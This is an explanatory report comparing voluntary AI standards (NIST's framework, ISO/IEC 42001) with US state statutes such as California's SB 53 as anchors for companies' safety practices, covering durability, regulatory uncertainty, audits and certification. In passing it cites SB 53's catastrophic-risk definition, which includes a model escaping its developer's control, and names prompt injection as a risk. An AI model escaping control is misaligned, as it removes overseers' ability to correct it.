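# Tying AI Safety Commitments to Standards or to Statutes When the Law Keeps Changing

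## Standards, statutes and the companies they address

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) usually explain their safety work by pointing to an outside text or duty. An anchor is the text or duty that gives a company its reason to keep a safety practice. A bank may check its loan-scoring software for bias because a state law requires it, and a software firm may keep written records of how it assesses risk because its customers expect it to follow a published standard. The two kinds of anchor that matter most in the United States are voluntary standards and state statutes. The main voluntary standards are the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and the statutes include California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53).

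Both standards and statutes have been changing. Since 2024, states have passed, postponed and replaced AI laws, opponents have sued over them, and the federal government has tried to displace them (together, legislative churn). NIST is also revising its framework. Anyone who relies on a company's safety commitments therefore has reason to ask about their durability, meaning how likely a practice is to continue at the same strength after the standard or law behind it changes or disappears. Some companies build a safety programme to satisfy a voluntary standard whatever the law requires (standards-anchored compliance). Others build it around the duties of a particular law (statute-anchored compliance). The argument for standards-anchored compliance begins with the fact that legislatures repeal laws. Supporters of statute-anchored compliance start from the fact that nobody can fine a company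 merely for ignoring a standard.

### Who writes each text, and who can change it

Five kinds of text come up in this debate, and they differ a good deal in how firmly they hold a company.

| Text | Who writes it | Who can change it, and how fast | What a company risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature, usually with the signature of a governor or president | The legislature, usually over months; a court can block it sooner | The penalties or lawsuits for which the statute provides |
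| Agency rule | A government agency, using power that a statute gives it | The agency, usually over months or years; also the legislature and the courts | Much the same as for a statute |
| Executive order | A president or governor | The same office-holder or a successor, in a day | Usually nothing directly, since most orders instruct officials |
| Voluntary standard | A standards body, after consulting industry and others | The standards body, usually over a year or more | No fine, but perhaps a lost certificate, contract or legal defence |
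| Company promise | The company | The company, at any time | Criticism and lost trust; a deception claim if it misled customers |

California's SB 53 shows how long a statute can take to pass. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the Act, dates the proposal to 7 January 2025 and the enactment to 29 September, nearly nine months later. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, reports that this was a second attempt, after the legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Repealing a statute takes the same formal steps as passing one, though a legislature in a hurry can complete them quickly.

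Legislatures often leave the details of a statute to an agency, whose rules bind companies much as the statute does. Federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and take comments before they adopt it. Agencies also issue policy statements explaining how they read existing law, which are easy to mistake for rules but do not have the same force.

Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a guide written for Congress, explains that an executive order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. A later president can generally revoke it. President Joe Biden signed an order on AI in October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. A president cannot repeal a statute by executive order, as the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump "Undo"?* points out. Executive orders are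 also usually addressed to federal officials, and Trump's own order against state AI laws, Executive Order 14365, is an example. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directs the attorney general to challenge state laws in court and the secretary of commerce to list the "onerous" ones, but it contains no instruction to any AI company.

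NIST is a measurement and standards agency within the US Department of Commerce, and it does not regulate AI companies. It published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after Congress asked for one in a 2020 statute. While drafting it, NIST issued a formal request for information, held three workshops and released two public drafts. NIST (2023) describes the framework as voluntary and fit for organisations of any size in any sector, and organises it under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. No legislature has to vote on a revision, but politicians can still influence the text. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

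The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a non-governmental body in Geneva whose members are national standards organisations. Its expert committees draft standards, and the members vote on them. ISO and its sister body, the International Electrotechnical Commission, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs a process rather than how well its product must perform. ISO does not issue certificates, so a company that wants one hires an independent certification body to audit it.

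When a company keeps a practice only on its own word, nothing outside the company holds it to that practice, except perhaps an audience that remembers the promise. The largest recent example dates from 29 September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk of xAI signed an accord at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies agreed to set up internal controls, bring in an independent external auditor to assess them, and have a board committee read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The signatories left open whether the steps might later be turned into law.

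### Safe harbor and preemption

A safe harbor links a statute to a standard by protecting a company from liability, wholly or partly, if it follows a named standard. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act includes one. A company facing a claim under the Act can argue in its defence that it followed a recognised risk-management framework such as NIST's, as Schmidt (2026) explains in *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*.

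SB 53 has a narrower version, limited to the reporting of serious incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly equal to the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal text then counts as complying with the state's reporting duty for as long as it follows that text. If it fails to do so, it violates the California statute. A federal guidance document that carries no penalties of its own can therefore become enforceable under state law, which blurs the distinction between a standard and a statute.

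Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) sets out how courts apply the principle. Preemption is express when Congress writes it into the statute. It is implied when a court infers it because federal regulation already covers the whole field, nobody could obey both laws at once, or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Congress can also choose how much state law to displace, by setting a floor that lets states demand more than federal law does or a ceiling that forbids them to.

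Preemption requires a federal statute or an agency rule with the force of law. An executive order alone does not displace a state law, as Mondaq's *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations* notes, so Executive Order 14365 left every state AI law in force. Congress could preempt those laws but so far has not. A ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws passed the House in 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). In case federal preemption does come, California's legislators wrote SB 53 so that it does not apply wherever federal law preempts it.

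### Frontier developers and deployers

People who argue about standards and statutes often have different kinds of companies in mind. A developer builds an AI model or system, and a deployer uses it to serve people or make decisions about them. Deployers include employers screening job applicants, hospitals, and landlords setting rents.

Frontier developers are the small group of developers that train the most powerful general-purpose models. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and a "large" frontier developer as one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The statute defines the catastrophic risks at issue as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage,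 in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

The harms people worry about from deployers are usually smaller and far more common. A system might turn down a qualified applicant, give a patient bad advice, or treat one group of people worse than another, and the person affected may never learn why.

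Most statutes apply to one group of companies. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the three states with laws on frontier developers. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 dealt mainly with discrimination by systems that make important decisions about people, and placed duties on both their developers and their deployers. Illinois also forbids employers to use AI in a discriminatory way. The Texas Act covers both developers and deployers but requires intent, so accidental harm does not violate it.

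More AI laws apply to deployers than to developers, and most of the deployer laws are narrow. MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) counted 136 AI-related laws that states enacted that year. Only 26 placed a duty on private developers or deployers, and 16 of those applied to deployers, in areas such as healthcare, chatbots and algorithmic pricing.

The standards cover both developers and deployers of AI. NIST wrote its framework for anyone "designing, developing, deploying, or using AI systems", and ISO/IEC 42001 has a similarly wide audience, so a frontier laboratory and a regional insurer can both truthfully say they follow the same document. This breadth is useful to a company that does both jobs, but it also means that readers learn little from "we follow NIST" unless they know which risks the company was managing.

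Because of the difference between deployers and developers, the repeal of a discrimination law is some evidence of how employers and insurers respond, but little evidence of whether a frontier laboratory would keep testing its models for weapons-related abilities. The leading House bill also distinguishes between the two. It would stop states from adding certain duties for developers but leave their rules for deployers in place.

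SB 53 and laws like Colorado's use "deploy" differently. In SB 53, to deploy a model means to make it available to a third party, so the deployer is the developer itself. Under laws like Colorado's, the deployer is the business that buys the AI system.

### One practice on three footings

Suppose a large frontier developer has finished training a model and plans to test, before releasing it, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

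When a company tests a model only because it promised to, it decides what to ask, which results would be worrying and who sees them. It may also give the government access. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give federal officials access to certain models for 30 days before deployment (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, 2026). According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), nothing in that order authorises mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. If a competitor is about to launch and the company drops the test to save three weeks, it has broken its promise but, in most cases, no legal obligation.

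Basing the same test on a standard makes it part of a routine. Under NIST's four functions, the company names the people responsible, works out where the model could do harm, measures the risk and acts on what it finds. Neither NIST's framework nor ISO/IEC 42001 lists biological questions to ask or sets a score above which the model must not be released. A standard adds a documented process that outsiders can examine, and a certified company that skips its own tests may have to explain why to an auditor. Managers who want to drop the test then have to deal with the paperwork, and perhaps with a customer whose contract mentions the certificate.

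A statute can make it unlawful to skip the test. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework that explains how it tests for and limits severe risks from its models. The framework must describe how the company sets the thresholds at which an ability becomes dangerous, and how it reviews its assessments when deciding whether to release a model. No later than the release, the company must publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under the framework, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

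SB 53 requires less than it may seem to. Like the standards, it sets no pass mark. The company writes its own framework and may weaken it later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million need not publish any test results. For a company just above that threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Illinois has gone further by requiring an independent auditor to check whether developers comply with their own policies. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) described this provision while the bill awaited the governor's signature.

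A deployer would run a different test, perhaps checking whether hiring software rejects older applicants more often than equally qualified younger ones. A statute can require such testing, but a legislature can later remove the requirement. When Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

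### Main changes in US AI law, 2024 to December 2026

- May 2024: Colorado enacts the first broad state AI law.
- September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes President Biden's executive order on AI.
- July 2025: The US Senate strikes out the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- August 2025: Colorado postpones the start of its AI Act to June 2026.
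- 29 September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws.
- December 2025: New York enacts its law on frontier developers, the RAISE Act.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 and the Texas Act take effect.
- 9 January 2026: The Justice Department forms its task force to challenge state AI laws, as Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) records.
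- 20 March 2026: The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.
- 14 May 2026: Colorado replaces its AI Act with a narrower law based on notice.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs the order on voluntary early access to frontier models.
- 4 June 2026: A bipartisan House draft proposes preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
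- 1 July 2026: The Federal Trade Commission seeks comment on a policy statement that treats some state AI laws as preempted.
- By October 2026: Illinois enacts its law on frontier developers.
- 19 November 2026: Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the House bill, calls for a federal floor in place of a ceiling.
- Early December 2026: Congress has still passed no statute that preempts state AI laws.

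## What makes a safety practice durable

One way to judge whether a safety practice is durable is to ask whether it would continue at the same strength if the standard or statute it is tied to were removed and nothing else changed. For example, if California repealed SB 53, would the developer that tests whether its models can help with biological weapons still test before each release, with as many staff, equally hard questions and the same willingness to delay a launch?

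Whether a safety practice is durable depends on which anchor disappears, since the same practice can withstand the repeal of a law but be fragile to the loss of one large customer. It also depends on how long after the loss one checks. Whoever assesses durability has to decide beforehand how to measure a practice's strength, because a company can cut a practice back a long way without abolishing it.

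Compliance doesn't make a safety practice durable, because a company that does what the law requires today might stop next year if the law no longer required it. Sincerity doesn't guarantee durability either. An executive who believes in testing can lose an argument with the board about cost, while a company whose managers think the tests are pointless may run them for a decade because its insurer requires them. A surviving written policy is even weaker evidence of durability, since it can stay on a company's website after the team that carried it out has gone.

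### What happened when Scotland stopped paying

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so the best evidence comes from other fields. A change in how British family doctors were paid comes close to an ideal experiment. From 2004, the National Health Service paid general practices across the UK for meeting targets, mostly for the care of chronic disease. Scotland abolished the payments in April 2016 but kept collecting data on some of the targets. England kept paying, so its results show roughly what would have happened in Scotland if the payments had continued.

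Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, compared Scotland and England on 16 measures of care. Three years after the payments stopped, Scotland's performance had declined significantly relative to England's on ten of them. The difference was 40 percentage points for recording a care plan for patients with serious mental illness, 23 points for screening the feet of diabetic patients, and 14 points for controlling high blood pressure. Flu vaccination showed no significant difference.

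Some of this decline may be in record-keeping rather than care. A doctor who is no longer paid for recording a foot examination may still do one, and a patient with no recent blood-pressure reading counts as a failure however healthy the patient is. Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, reviewed 30 studies of the scheme and could not cleanly separate changes in care from changes in record-keeping. Across 31 measures that lost their payments, they found recorded quality a median of 12.8 points below the earlier trend after three years. Introducing payments had raised it by a median of only 0.7 points over the same length of time.

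Morales and colleagues report that screening for problem drinking in England fell below its original level after the payments for it stopped. One theory is that payment crowds out professional motivation, which does not return when the payment ends. If legal duties work in the same way, passing and then repealing an AI law could do lasting damage to a practice that companies had kept up voluntarily. This is speculative, since payments and legal duties support a practice in different ways.

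### Hard cases

A practice with two anchors can look more durable than it is. In 2006 the health service stopped paying for eight of its measures, and a study that followed them to 2012 found no decline. But seven of the eight still had partial support from another payment. For instance, doctors were no longer paid for measuring heart patients' blood pressure, but they were still paid for controlling it, which they could not show without measuring it. Applying the counterfactual test properly to a practice with two anchors means removing each anchor alone and then both together.

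British listed companies had to publish quarterly statements from 2007 until the regulator dropped the rule in November 2014. *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies* (Pozen, Nallareddy and Rajgopal, 2017) found that only 45 of 471 companies had stopped by the end of 2015. Those 45 were relatively small and probably had few shareholders from countries such as the United States, where quarterly reports are normal. *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2017) reported that they also lost coverage by financial analysts. For larger companies, investors' expectations seem to have replaced the law as the reason to report.

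In March 2016 the Investment Association, the trade body for UK fund managers, changed its advice and called on companies to stop reporting quarterly. By September 2017 more than 40 per cent of the 100 largest listed companies and more than 60 per cent of the next 250 issued no quarterly reports (Cheek, 2017, *Companies increase long-term focus as quarterly reporting falls*). The two counts cover different groups of companies, so the size of the change is uncertain. Still, anyone who called quarterly reporting durable at the end of 2015 would have been wrong within two years.

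The United States may run a similar experiment. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed making quarterly reports optional. *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) predicts that many companies that switch to semiannual reports would still release important figures every quarter, at least at first.

A company can also keep a practice only in name. The British rule required only a general description of a company's position, not financial statements. Pozen and colleagues found that in 2009 only 5 per cent of the companies that had started reporting because of the rule gave both sales and earnings figures, and that some reports ran to a few cursory pages. A company that went on issuing such a report after 2014 would pass the counterfactual test without telling its shareholders much. An AI developer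 that asks each new model a dozen easy questions could pass it in the same way. Calling a practice durable is therefore little praise unless one also knows how strong it was to begin with.

Some practices continue because undoing them would take a lot of work. A company that has built activity logs into its software may leave them running after a repeal because removing them would take engineers several weeks. This counts as durability, but it may last only until the company next rebuilds the software. Testing new models for dangerous abilities has much less of this protection, because the company has to repeat the work for every model and could cut it at any release.

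### The value of waiting

Uncertain law also affects whether companies adopt a practice at all. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) starts from the observation that most investments are irreversible, meaning that a company that changes its mind cannot get all its money back. When the future is uncertain, a company that waits can learn more before it commits. Economists call the value of this opportunity the option value of waiting, and a company gives it up by investing. In a related working paper, Pindyck calculated that even moderate uncertainty makes a company's optimal capacity much smaller than it would be if the investment were reversible.

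A small example shows how this works. Suppose a safety control costs 10 to build. A law may take effect in year two, with a probability of 0.5 that it survives until then. If it survives, the control saves the company 16 in that year, mainly in penalties. Companies preparing for Colorado's AI Act, which the legislature postponed and then replaced before it took effect, faced a choice of roughly this kind. Leaving out discounting, the expected values are:

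- Build now: −10 + (0.5 × 16) = −2
- Wait, and build only if the law survives: 0.5 × (16 − 10) = 3

Waiting is worth 5 more than building now, because building now carries a 50 per cent chance of wasting 10. The company also loses no income by waiting, because the control earns none in year one. Even if the law had a 90 per cent chance of surviving, waiting would be worth 5.4 and building now 4.4.

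Suppose the control also earns the company a certificate under a voluntary standard, and the certificate brings in contracts worth 4 a year whether or not the law survives.

| Choice | Law survives | Law falls | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now, no certificate | 6 | −10 | −2 |
| Wait, no certificate | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Build now, with certificate | 14 | −2 | 6 |
| Wait, with certificate | 10 | 0 | 5 |

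With the certificate, the company does best to build at once. Two years of contracts bring in 8, less than the cost of 10, and the law alone gives the company no reason to hurry. Together, the contracts and the law justify building now as long as the law has more than a one-in-three chance of surviving.

By the time of a repeal, the company has spent the 10 and cannot recover it, so whether it keeps the control depends on how the running cost compares with what the control still earns. Without the certificate, the control earns nothing, and any running cost is a reason to switch it off. With the certificate, it earns 4 a year, so the company gains 1 by keeping a control that costs 3 a year to run and loses 1 by keeping one that costs 5. If dismantling the control would cost 2, the company would keep even the more expensive one, because losing 1 is better than losing 2. Coal plant owners in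 the eastern United States, for example, ran their equipment for removing nitrogen oxides less once pollution permits became cheaper than the chemicals needed to run it.

A running cost also makes building early less attractive. With the certificate and a running cost of 3 a year, building now is worth 0 and waiting is worth 3.5. A company that has such a control probably built it because an earlier law required it.

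### Coal plants and the courts

The theory predicts delay, and power plants are a good place to look for it because pollution equipment is expensive and lawsuits over environmental rules can last for years. In 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced a rule that, starting in 2010, would double the number of permits coal plants in eastern states had to surrender for each ton of sulphur dioxide. Florida, Minnesota and Texas argued in court that the rule should not cover them. Plants there did not learn until December 2008 that the rule would cover Florida and Texas but not Minnesota.

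Dorsey (2017), in *Waiting on the Courts*, compared 81 coal-fired units in those three states with 880 in the other states under the rule and 200 elsewhere, before and after the announcement. The published version, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), reports that pollution cuts were 13 per cent smaller on average at the plants facing more doubt. Their owners installed fewer scrubbers, the costly devices that strip sulphur from exhaust gases, and many installed them only after the ruling. The delay added $124 million to the cost of compliance.

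At the outset, about 40 per cent of units in the three states already had scrubbers, against 15 per cent in the other states under the rule, so the three states had less pollution left to cut. Dorsey adjusted for such differences and found similar results among companies that owned plants in both groups of states, which makes the finding fairly convincing.

While they waited, the owners bought permits or switched to coal with less sulphur, both of which they could stop doing at any time. An AI company unsure about a law could similarly hire a contractor to test one model instead of building a permanent testing team. The model would be tested, but the company could drop the practice afterwards at little expense.

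A second study, *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity* (Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang, 2025), complicates the argument for legal certainty. It examines a federal rule on mercury and other toxic emissions that the agency completed in 2012 and that survived repeated challenges. It estimates plant owners' expectations by comparing closures under the rule with closures in states that had stable rules of their own. By this estimate, owners were certain in 2012 that the agency would enforce the rule, put the chance at only 43 per cent in 2014, and were almost certain again in 2015. Settling whether the rule would be enforced in 2012 would have raised profits by $1.39 billion, but also increased the cost of pollution by $0.65 billion to $1.78 billion.

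Pollution would have risen without the uncertainty, which was driving weak plants out of business. Gowrisankaran and colleagues give the example of a plant that expects to earn $50 million and faces an even chance of having to buy $200 million of equipment. It closes because staying open would lose it $50 million on average. If the court ruled first, the plant would close only half the time. An employer unsure whether it will have to audit a hiring tool might likewise stop using it, which would remove any risk the tool posed to applicants.

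A state's regulatory record also affects investment. *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment* (Fabrizio, 2013) studied state laws requiring electricity from renewable sources. The laws increased investment in renewable plants on average, but by significantly less in states that had reversed their regulations before. Companies may therefore respond more slowly to a new AI law if the legislature has repealed an earlier one.

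The effects are smaller across the whole economy. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty* (Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty with an index built from newspaper articles and uses 146 political events to separate the effects of this uncertainty from those of the wider economy. It estimates that a 50 per cent rise in uncertainty, about the size of the rise in the 2016–2020 election cycle, cuts private investment by nearly 2 per cent. Oil, gas, mining and utility companies invested more for a time, possibly to complete polluting projects before stricter rules arrived.

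### What the example leaves out

The most questionable assumption in the worked example is that the certificate keeps its value when the law is repealed. Customers may ask for a certificate only because the law makes them nervous. If they stop asking after a repeal, building now is worth 4 and waiting is still worth 5, so the company waits. One would need to know why customers wanted the certificate before counting on a standard to support a practice after a repeal.

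The example also treats the law's chances as fixed, although companies lobby and sue to change them. It considers only building or not building, although coal plants had cheaper and more reversible options. It ignores competitors and assumes the company can afford the control. *Pollution Abatement Investment under Financial Frictions and Policy Uncertainty* (2023) finds that firms short of finance are less likely than other firms to invest in cutting pollution, and that uncertainty about future rules widens this gap. A start-up may therefore postpone a safety control that a richer rival would build at once.

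All these calculations include only the company's own money. If the control would have prevented an accident in year one, the delay harms the victims, but waiting still looks like the better choice to the company's managers unless the victims can make the company pay.

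## What following NIST or ISO 42001 commits a company to

In the worked example, building a safety control early made sense because a certificate brought in contracts whether or not the law survived. Companies can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001. They can't be certified to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, so a company that follows it can usually show customers only its own account of what it did. Under either document, a company looks for risks, measures them, decides what to do about them, and sets its own limit on how much risk is acceptable.

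### NIST's four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions, which contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a result, such as a record or a working procedure, and the company chooses how to achieve it.

| Function | Subcategories | Subject | One expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | Policies, responsibilities, training and suppliers | Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk |
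| Map | 18 | What the system is for and whom it could harm | The company writes down how much risk it will tolerate |
| Measure | 22 | Testing before release and monitoring afterwards | The company regularly evaluates the system for safety risks |
| Manage | 13 | Whether to proceed, and how to deal with risks and incidents | Staff can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways |

NIST expects most companies to set up the govern function first, then map a system's risks before they measure and manage them.

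One subcategory of NIST's framework, Measure 2.1, reads: "Test sets, metrics, and details about the tools used during TEVV are documented." TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. A developer that tests a chatbot's knowledge of biology could satisfy this with a file containing the questions, the version of the model, the scoring rules, the software that ran the test and the names of the people who graded the answers. The file would be useful, because anyone who read it later could judge whether the test was any good. But Measure 2.1 doesn't set how many questions a test must have or how hard they must be, so a developer could satisfy it by documenting a dozen easy ones.

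Other subcategories deal with the quality of the testing. Under Measure 1.3, a company involves independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system, and under Measure 2.13 it evaluates whether its own metrics work. But a company can leave these out. NIST says the framework's actions are not a checklist, and accepts that some organisations will select only some of the categories. A company that says "We follow NIST" may therefore have adopted ten subcategories or all 72. NIST does not certify anyone against the framework or set a pass mark.

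In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, a supplement for systems that produce text, images and other content. According to the data-software company Alation (2026), the profile adds 12 risks to the framework, including confabulation (confident false statements), prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a system) and easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The framework's four functions do not mention these weapons by name. For each risk, the profile suggests actions under the same four functions, which are voluntary like the rest of the framework. NIST is also revising the framework itself, and in March NIST (2026) still listed the new version as upcoming.

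### The clauses and controls of ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same text in many countries, and no US legislature can repeal it. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024), and the European standards body CEN approved the ISO (2023) text without modification in March 2026.

Its requirements use the word "shall", and a company that wants a certificate has to meet them. They fill seven clauses:

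- Clause 4: decide which activities the management system covers, and what the law and other interested parties expect.
- Clause 5: have top management adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility for it.
- Clause 6: set criteria for acceptable risk, then plan how to assess and treat risks and how to assess effects on people and societies.
- Clause 7: provide money, competent staff and proper records.
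- Clause 8: carry out the plans, and repeat the assessments at planned intervals and when something significant changes.
- Clause 9: monitor the results, run internal audits and have top management review the system.
- Clause 10: correct failures and deal with their causes.

ISO 42001 has the same structure as other ISO management standards, including those for quality and information security. A company that already holds a security certificate can reuse many of its procedures for documents, audits and reviews, which lowers the cost of extending them to AI.

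Annex A of ISO 42001 lists 38 controls, which are measures a company can use to manage risks. They range from documenting where training data came from to keeping logs while a system is in use. Control A.3.3, for instance, requires "a process to report concerns" about the organisation's role with respect to an AI system. An auditor would probably want to see a written procedure, evidence that employees know about it, and a record of past reports and how managers responded. Guidance in Annex B recommends that staff be able to report anonymously and that the company protect them from reprisals. A company doesn't have to follow this guidance or justify departing from it, so two certified companies can offer their employees very different protection.

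The statement of applicability determines which controls apply. In it, a company lists the controls it needs and justifies each one it includes or excludes. It must compare its list with Annex A to check that it has missed nothing necessary, but it doesn't have to use every control there and may design its own. *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls*, a guide from the compliance-software company SureCloud, quotes the company's chief product officer, Matt Davies, who says he regularly sees companies mark half of Annex A "not applicable" without evidence. Davies adds that auditors check this first, so they may catch unsupported exclusions.

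The Bureau of Indian Standards text lists grounds for excluding a control, including that a risk assessment found no need for it and that no outside requirement calls for it. The second ground makes the standard less independent of the law than it looks. Suppose an employer tests its hiring software for bias mainly because a state law requires it. If the state repeals the law, the employer may be able to remove the control from its statement and keep its certificate. It would still have to show that its risk assessment did not call for the test, but the employer carries out that assessment itself.

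### Audits and auditors

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes a two-stage audit in its guide *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Auditors first review the company's documents and the design of its management system, then examine whether the system works in practice. According to another of its guides, *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework*, the second stage usually takes one to three weeks, during which auditors interview staff and watch them work. The company must address any failures they find before it is certified.

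An ISO 42001 certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the second and third years. AI developers often release several models in that time, and an auditor may not review how a company handled a release until many months after the public began using the model. The audit can improve procedures for the next release, but it isn't a check that every model must pass.

In July 2025, ISO published a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), for the bodies that carry out these audits. It forbids them to advise their certification clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or to perform the clients' internal audits. Without that rule, a firm could audit its own advice. Some conflict of interest remains, because the company still chooses and pays its auditor.

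Each auditor needs at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, 24 hours of training, and recent experience of auditing management systems. Someone who had spent three years in data protection and one working on AI could meet the work-experience requirement for auditing a frontier developer. The audit team as a whole must understand the client's technology and business, but ISO/IEC 42006 does not specifically require expertise in biological weapons or other catastrophic risks. Experienced team leaders are scarce. A leader normally needs to have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but until the end of 2027 three information-security audits are enough.

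Frontier developers also have secrets to protect. Before an audit, the client must report any relevant information that it cannot show the auditors, such as source code or raw data. The certification body then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that information. If it can't, the audit cannot go ahead until the two sides agree on access. How well this works depends on whether the certification body is willing to turn down a paying client.

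Accreditation bodies assess the competence of certification bodies. The British and Dutch accreditation bodies have both accredited BSI, the British standards and certification company, for ISO/IEC 42001. A buyer who sees a certificate should check that its issuer is accredited for that standard.

### Who holds a certificate, and for what

Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, announced an ISO 42001 certificate in November 2024. It covers four services: Bedrock, which lets customers use AI models from several developers; Q Business, an assistant for office work; Textract, which extracts text from documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings.

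AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* reports that the frontier developer Anthropic was certified to ISO 42001 in January 2025, and lists IBM's Granite models, the software company UiPath and Singapore's Changi Airport as later examples. It also calls Anthropic's certificate the first, although AWS had announced its own two months earlier. Both companies were certified before ISO/IEC 42006 gave certification bodies specific rules for AI; until then, they had only the general rules for auditing management systems.

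The certificate of the Danish company Auditdata (2026) shows how much an outsider can learn from such a document. It covers the company's use of AI in software development, consulting and internal processes. It refers to version 02 of the company's statement of applicability, dated 12 March 2026, and sets 9 April 2027 as the latest date for the first surveillance visit. It also says that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services"; ISO/IEC 42006 requires a statement to this effect. Auditdata may therefore advertise its certified management system, but may not use the certificate to label a product as certified. A customer who wants to know which controls the company left out has to ask for the statement of applicability, which the company need only make available "as appropriate".

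Estimates of the number of ISO 42001 certificates come mostly from businesses that profit from certification. NovelVista, a training company, cites industry estimates of about 350 certified organisations worldwide by mid-2026 and notes that ISO keeps no official count. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, put the number at fewer than 500 early that year. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), which reproduces ISO's annual count, lists 96,709 certificates for information security, or nearly 200 for every AI certificate even on the higher estimate.

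Far more companies claim to be working towards the standard. In a survey reported by BSI, 26 per cent of respondents said their organisation was taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001. Aligning with a standard involves no outside audit, and a company that stops loses nothing a customer could look up.

### A model that gives dangerous biological help

Suppose a developer tests a new model before release by giving people without scientific training a planning task that would be a step towards a biological weapon. Of the participants, 10 per cent succeed without the model and 30 per cent succeed with it. The figures are invented, but frontier developers run tests of this general kind. A developer that followed both documents in full would do roughly the following.

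| Step | NIST's framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the finding | Estimate how likely and how large the harm is | Assess the consequences for people and societies, including those of foreseeable misuse |
| Compare it with a limit | Use the company's own risk tolerance | Use the company's own risk criteria |
| Choose a response | Mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept the risk | Choose controls and write a treatment plan |
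| Decide on release | Determine whether deployment should proceed | Check the company's release requirements, and have designated managers accept the remaining risk |
| Keep a record | Document the remaining risks to buyers and users | Document the assessments, the treatment and its results |

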